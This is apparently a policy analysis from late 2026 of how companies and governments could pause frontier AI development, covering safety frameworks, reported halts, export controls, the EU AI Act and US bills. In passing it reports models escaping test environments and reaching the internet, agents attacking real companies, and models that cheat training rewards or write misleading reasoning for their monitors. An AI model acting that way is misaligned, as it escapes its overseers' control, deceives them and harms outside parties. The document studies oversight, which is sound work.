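The companies also have written safety frameworks. Anthropic, which now talks about pausing more than the others do, has made its framework less strict about it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that commitment in a February 2026 revision, arguing that stopping alone while others carried on could leave the world less safe. The revision substituted a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

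The conditional promise of June came about four months after Anthropic gave up a promise that did not depend on its rivals. The version in force since July does not require a stop when AI has doubled the pace of research.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop further development of a model that can fully automate AI research until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of such a model is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a generation of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the second test was met. An earlier halt would depend on someone recognising that an agent had met the first test.

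OpenAI also decides when its safeguards are adequate, and its framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and conclude that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind responds to automated AI research mainly with tighter security and a safety review before large internal deployments.

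A company could therefore be developing AI three or four times as fast as before without these rules clearly requiring it to stop.

### What companies have held back

The delays that companies have made public since August did not come from thresholds of this kind.

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | frontier training | an unreleased model escaped its test environment |
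| September | OpenAI | training of its most powerful models | an internal model got past safeguards and reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | security concerns among its researchers |
| November | Anthropic | pre-training of its next model | a precaution |
| 30 November | Anthropic | general release of new frontier models | to let safety measures keep up |

The first two rows may describe the same halt. Heath (2026) reported it on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and Ruwitch (2026) did so six days later in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*, but Lotz dates a very similar halt to September. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a leading company stopped training once or twice, which shows how little they can verify. If the August date is right, OpenAI's most substantial stop came before Amodei's essay, in reaction to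 an incident at OpenAI itself.

The September release delay is the clearest case of a company giving something up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. The delay was real, though OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, which may have affected the timing of the announcement.

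Releases soon resumed. OpenAI's successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. Epoch AI ranked these two models above all others on its capabilities index. Anthropic did not pause its releases until after that.

There is no sign so far that the underlying pace has slowed, but a modest slowdown would not show up yet. METR's assessment of Anthropic ended in October and mostly describes the months before September. If METR's time horizons doubled every 110 days, they would grow about 1.7-fold in the twelve weeks between Amodei's first essay and early December. If companies had slowed by a quarter, the growth would be about 1.5-fold, and no current test can reliably distinguish the two.

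Public models are also a poor guide to what the companies have. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones on sale, and that staff have found the stronger models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. In one public sign of the gap, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

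These anonymous sources say that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want to stop training new models altogether. The sources described models that cheat to earn rewards in training, and models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Nobody knows how many colleagues agree with them, so "many" could be a small share of the staff. But they have seen systems that almost no one else has, and they are raising these concerns despite having a financial interest in selling those systems.

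OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

That last remark is relevant to an option that staff at both companies are debating, which is to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. This would look like restraint to outsiders, but the models could go on speeding up research, and customers and independent testers would no longer see how capable they had become. Only embedded evaluators could notice, and they would be there at the company's invitation.

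## Government powers to slow or halt development

Governments can set binding limits, unlike the companies, whose promises are voluntary. Their powers over AI vary in who can order a halt, what evidence they need, how quickly the order takes effect and whether it covers models a company uses only internally.

### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The US government has already forced two AI models off the market without using a law written for AI. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Lutnick ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026).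 Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and did so within hours. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but those concerned particular buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary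 Lutnick stretched laws on transferring technology to cover merely using a model, so it was unclear whether the order was lawful.

Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to get around the models' safeguards. The company called these flaws minor and common to other models. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", LBC reported. Without a published standard, other developers could not tell what might bring a similar order. Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. Chan and colleagues warned about this kind of selective use.

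The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It had let a few approved organisations use Mythos 5 again the week before. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic first had to agree to security commitments. Axios added that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so officials could also get results without a formal order.

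The episode is the best evidence that a government can act within hours of deciding to. But the order only restricted who could use two finished models. American staff could still use them for research, and Anthropic could still train new ones. Using the same power against a runaway self-improvement loop would cut off the company's customers and foreign researchers, while the loop continued with fewer people watching it.

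### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act deals with AI directly, unlike export law. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

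The Commission can request documents without showing any danger. To demand measures against a risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern about an EU-wide risk. This standard is lower than proof of imminent catastrophe, but an evaluation takes time.

The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were the Commission's first test in enforcing the EU's AI rules (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents. The AI Office, which enforces the rules for the Commission, found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the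 replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January.

By then, nearly 20 weeks had passed since OpenAI disclosed its breach, and 18 since the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission had not yet opened a case or restricted a model. If capability doubles every four months, it slightly more than doubled in the time since the disclosure. Part of the delay may be because the Commission was using new powers for the first time, and later cases could go faster. It also had less reason to hurry because both companies had stopped the tests in question.

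The companies may also have a defence. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers these tests. The exemption applies to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. On a plain reading, that includes a cybersecurity test on an unreleased model inside the developer's own systems.

Two other parts of the Act support the Commission. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents attacked real companies. However, the developers meant to isolate the tests, and an accident may not count as real-world testing. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt, but a company can argue that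 the duty begins only once the model is on the market.

The defence is weaker for any model already on sale in Europe at the time of the tests than for the unreleased research models that both companies were also testing. Unreleased research models matter most for self-improvement, and a Commission win over a model already on sale could leave open whether the defence holds for them.

Even if the Commission won completely, it would have limited control over the self-improvement loop. Its strongest measures keep a model off the European market, but they don't affect a model the company never planned to sell there. The Commission could try to order changes to a company's internal work and fine it for refusing. An American company might comply to keep its European customers, but the Commission could not easily check what the company does in its American data centres.

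### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their AI from hacking into other systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord also covers internal controls and oversight by company boards.

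The accord is voluntary, and nobody can use it to order a halt. Trump compared it to a constitution, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead and letting companies police themselves. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The board might be able to order a halt if it had legal powers, but he did not say what powers it would have or who would sit on it.

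The White House announced the first deadlines two months later, on 3 December. It said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards they are supposed to apply are settled.

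If the companies meet both deadlines, auditors and standards will be in place about four months after the accord was signed. That is fast for a government programme, and a law can take years. Auditors could also examine models a company uses only internally, if the company lets them. They could then supply the evidence needed to use other powers, provided they can report their findings to someone with authority to act.

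An earlier federal scheme had the same weakness. On 2 June, Trump issued an executive order creating a voluntary review process for frontier models. The review framework was still secret in September, when a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy group, asked him to release it. Outsiders could not tell what the reviewers tested for or what they would do if a model failed.

### The FRONTIER Act

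The main bill before Congress would give the government a direct power to halt development. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with several colleagues on 23 July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after making a written finding that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how this would work:

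1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
2. A final order requires the written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
3. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

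If a final order directly followed a provisional one, the two together would last 135 days. Defying an order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill's top category covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, or about $9 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would roughly double the smallest companies' daily costs. The leading companies spend much more, and the threat of criminal charges for wilful violations would probably deter them more than the fine.

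Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators licensed by the government. The largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the Secretary took a week to decide, a halt could begin ten days after the evaluator's finding. The licensing rules would not be due until 180 days after the bill became law, so the Secretary would probably need other evidence for at least the first few months.

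The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Faster AI research is not on this list, so METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled would not have justified an order by itself.

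The FRONTIER Act would therefore let the government halt development in an emergency, but not control its pace. The government could act only when danger was close, which leaves little room for slow detection or a wrong judgement. On the other hand, it could not stop work on a model merely because the model was powerful, and a company could expect any halt to end unless the evidence for it held up.

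The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has gaps. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As methods improve, developers could build equally capable models that fall below the threshold. The bill's definition also refers to models "made available or used" in commerce between states or countries. A company might argue that this excludes a model still in training, although the bill's explicit power over development makes that argument weak.

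The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would also require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. OpenAI needed ten days after the July alert to find and stop every version of its research model, so it could not have fully complied with an order to halt the model immediately. Regular shutdown drills would show whether a company could stop a model faster.

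### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft uses almost the same measure of harm as the FRONTIER Act. The government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would again have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

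After that report, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary order a halt and defend it afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block might harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

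Courts can issue temporary orders within days, but a contested case about the inner workings of a new model could take weeks or months. A company could keep using the model in the meantime unless the court ordered it to stop. The department would also have to rely on technical evidence that the company understands much better than the government does.

The Fable 5 episode is a good argument for going to court before ordering a halt. One official acted by secret letter on disputed evidence, which a judge could have asked to see. But the FRONTIER Act would also address most of this problem, since each order would have to state its basis and what the company must do to end it, and the company could challenge it quickly. Going to court first protects a company from a mistaken halt, but the delay could endanger the public, and a few weeks of lost sales seem less serious than dozens of deaths or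 more.

The two bills also treat evaluators differently. Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves, and the companies they assess may pay them as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law to tighten the rules.

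Both bills would override state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of such risks. But according to Hashim, it improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, with good provisions on company security and on handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws.

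### A legal wait before a model can improve its successor

Amodei's November essay goes beyond his company's draft. He outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limits would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research.

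Once Congress enacted this limit, the wait would begin automatically with every new frontier model, and nobody would need to order it or prove that the model was dangerous. The wait would also apply inside the company before any customer had seen the model, which is where most other government powers are weakest.

The length of the wait determines how much overseers could do before it ends. In the earlier example of a regulator's 16-week response, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would cover only detection. A 60-day wait would also cover assessment and part of the decision, and a 90-day wait would cover all three stages, so the regulator could decide before the model began to work on its successor. But a wait does not by itself make anyone examine the model, so the speed limit depends on the testing and embedded evaluators in the same proposal.

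In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that a self-improvement loop might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total at most 12 weeks, and the longer waits that Amodei wants in law would total at most 12 to 18 months. Häggström wants companies to stop altogether, but his example shows how much the proposal's value depends on the length of the wait that Congress chooses.

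A regulator could check compliance with part of the rule using the internal access dates that METR used at Anthropic. It could check whether the company had waited using a log of what staff then did with the model. Some work would be hard to classify by purpose. Safety research would remain legal during the wait, but a better method for training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more capable. A company might also claim that a model it was still adjusting had not finished training, although a rule could close that loophole by banning any research use before the wait ends.

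### Where routine development ends

A law against full recursive self-improvement must also define it. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, aims to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and to identify which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A configuration is the way a company sets up the work, as opposed to how capable its model is.

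It is useful to distinguish between a model working under an engineer's close review and the same model making a series of changes to its successor with nobody checking until the end. A threshold based on compute or test scores treats these two cases alike. A ban on using AI in AI research would also treat them alike, stopping ordinary coding help along with the dangerous unchecked work.

A regulator could also check how AI agents are configured sooner than it could measure a speed-up in development. METR took eleven weeks to measure one at Anthropic, whereas an inspector could look up in a day who can approve a change, what an agent has permission to alter and whether it can start a training run. Stronger safeguards could then apply before there was any speed-up to measure.

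However, an arrangement with a human approver can look routine even if the approval is only a formality, so a workable definition would need to cover how often reviewers reject something. It would also need to account for gradual change, since a company may automate one more step each month without ever making an obvious switch to recursive self-improvement.

### How quickly each power could work

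The American bills and the speed limit cannot stop anything until they become law. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If a new version took a year to pass, AI capability would grow eightfold in that year at its recent pace.

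Detection could take longer than any legal step. A Commerce Secretary with the power to halt OpenAI's agents within a day would have had nothing to act on while the company's own leaders did not know about the message board. Duties to report incidents don't solve this, because a company can report only what it has noticed. Evaluators with constant access might notice sooner, but of these measures only the speed limit would work if nobody noticed anything.

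The times in the table therefore start when officials have usable evidence, and they assume that Congress has already passed the bills and the speed limit. All except the time for the export-control order, which has a precedent, are rough estimates based on each instrument's procedure and, for the EU, on its first case.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who can order a halt | Evidence needed | Likely time to a halt | Covers internal use? |
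|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control order | used in June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | no published standard | hours to days | only by foreign nationals |
| EU AI Act | in force | European Commission | breach of the rules or serious concern about a large-scale risk | six months or more | disputed |
| White House Accord | voluntary | nobody | none specified | no power to halt | only if companies allow it |
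| FRONTIER Act | bill | Commerce Secretary | finding of imminent catastrophic risk | days to weeks | yes, and development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | bill | Department of Homeland Security | risk of catastrophic harm | days to weeks | unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | under revision | federal court | imminent risk, shown in court | weeks to months | covers "use" of a model |
| Amodei's speed limit | proposal | nobody, since it is automatic | none | immediate, for 60 to 90 days | yes, for AI research |
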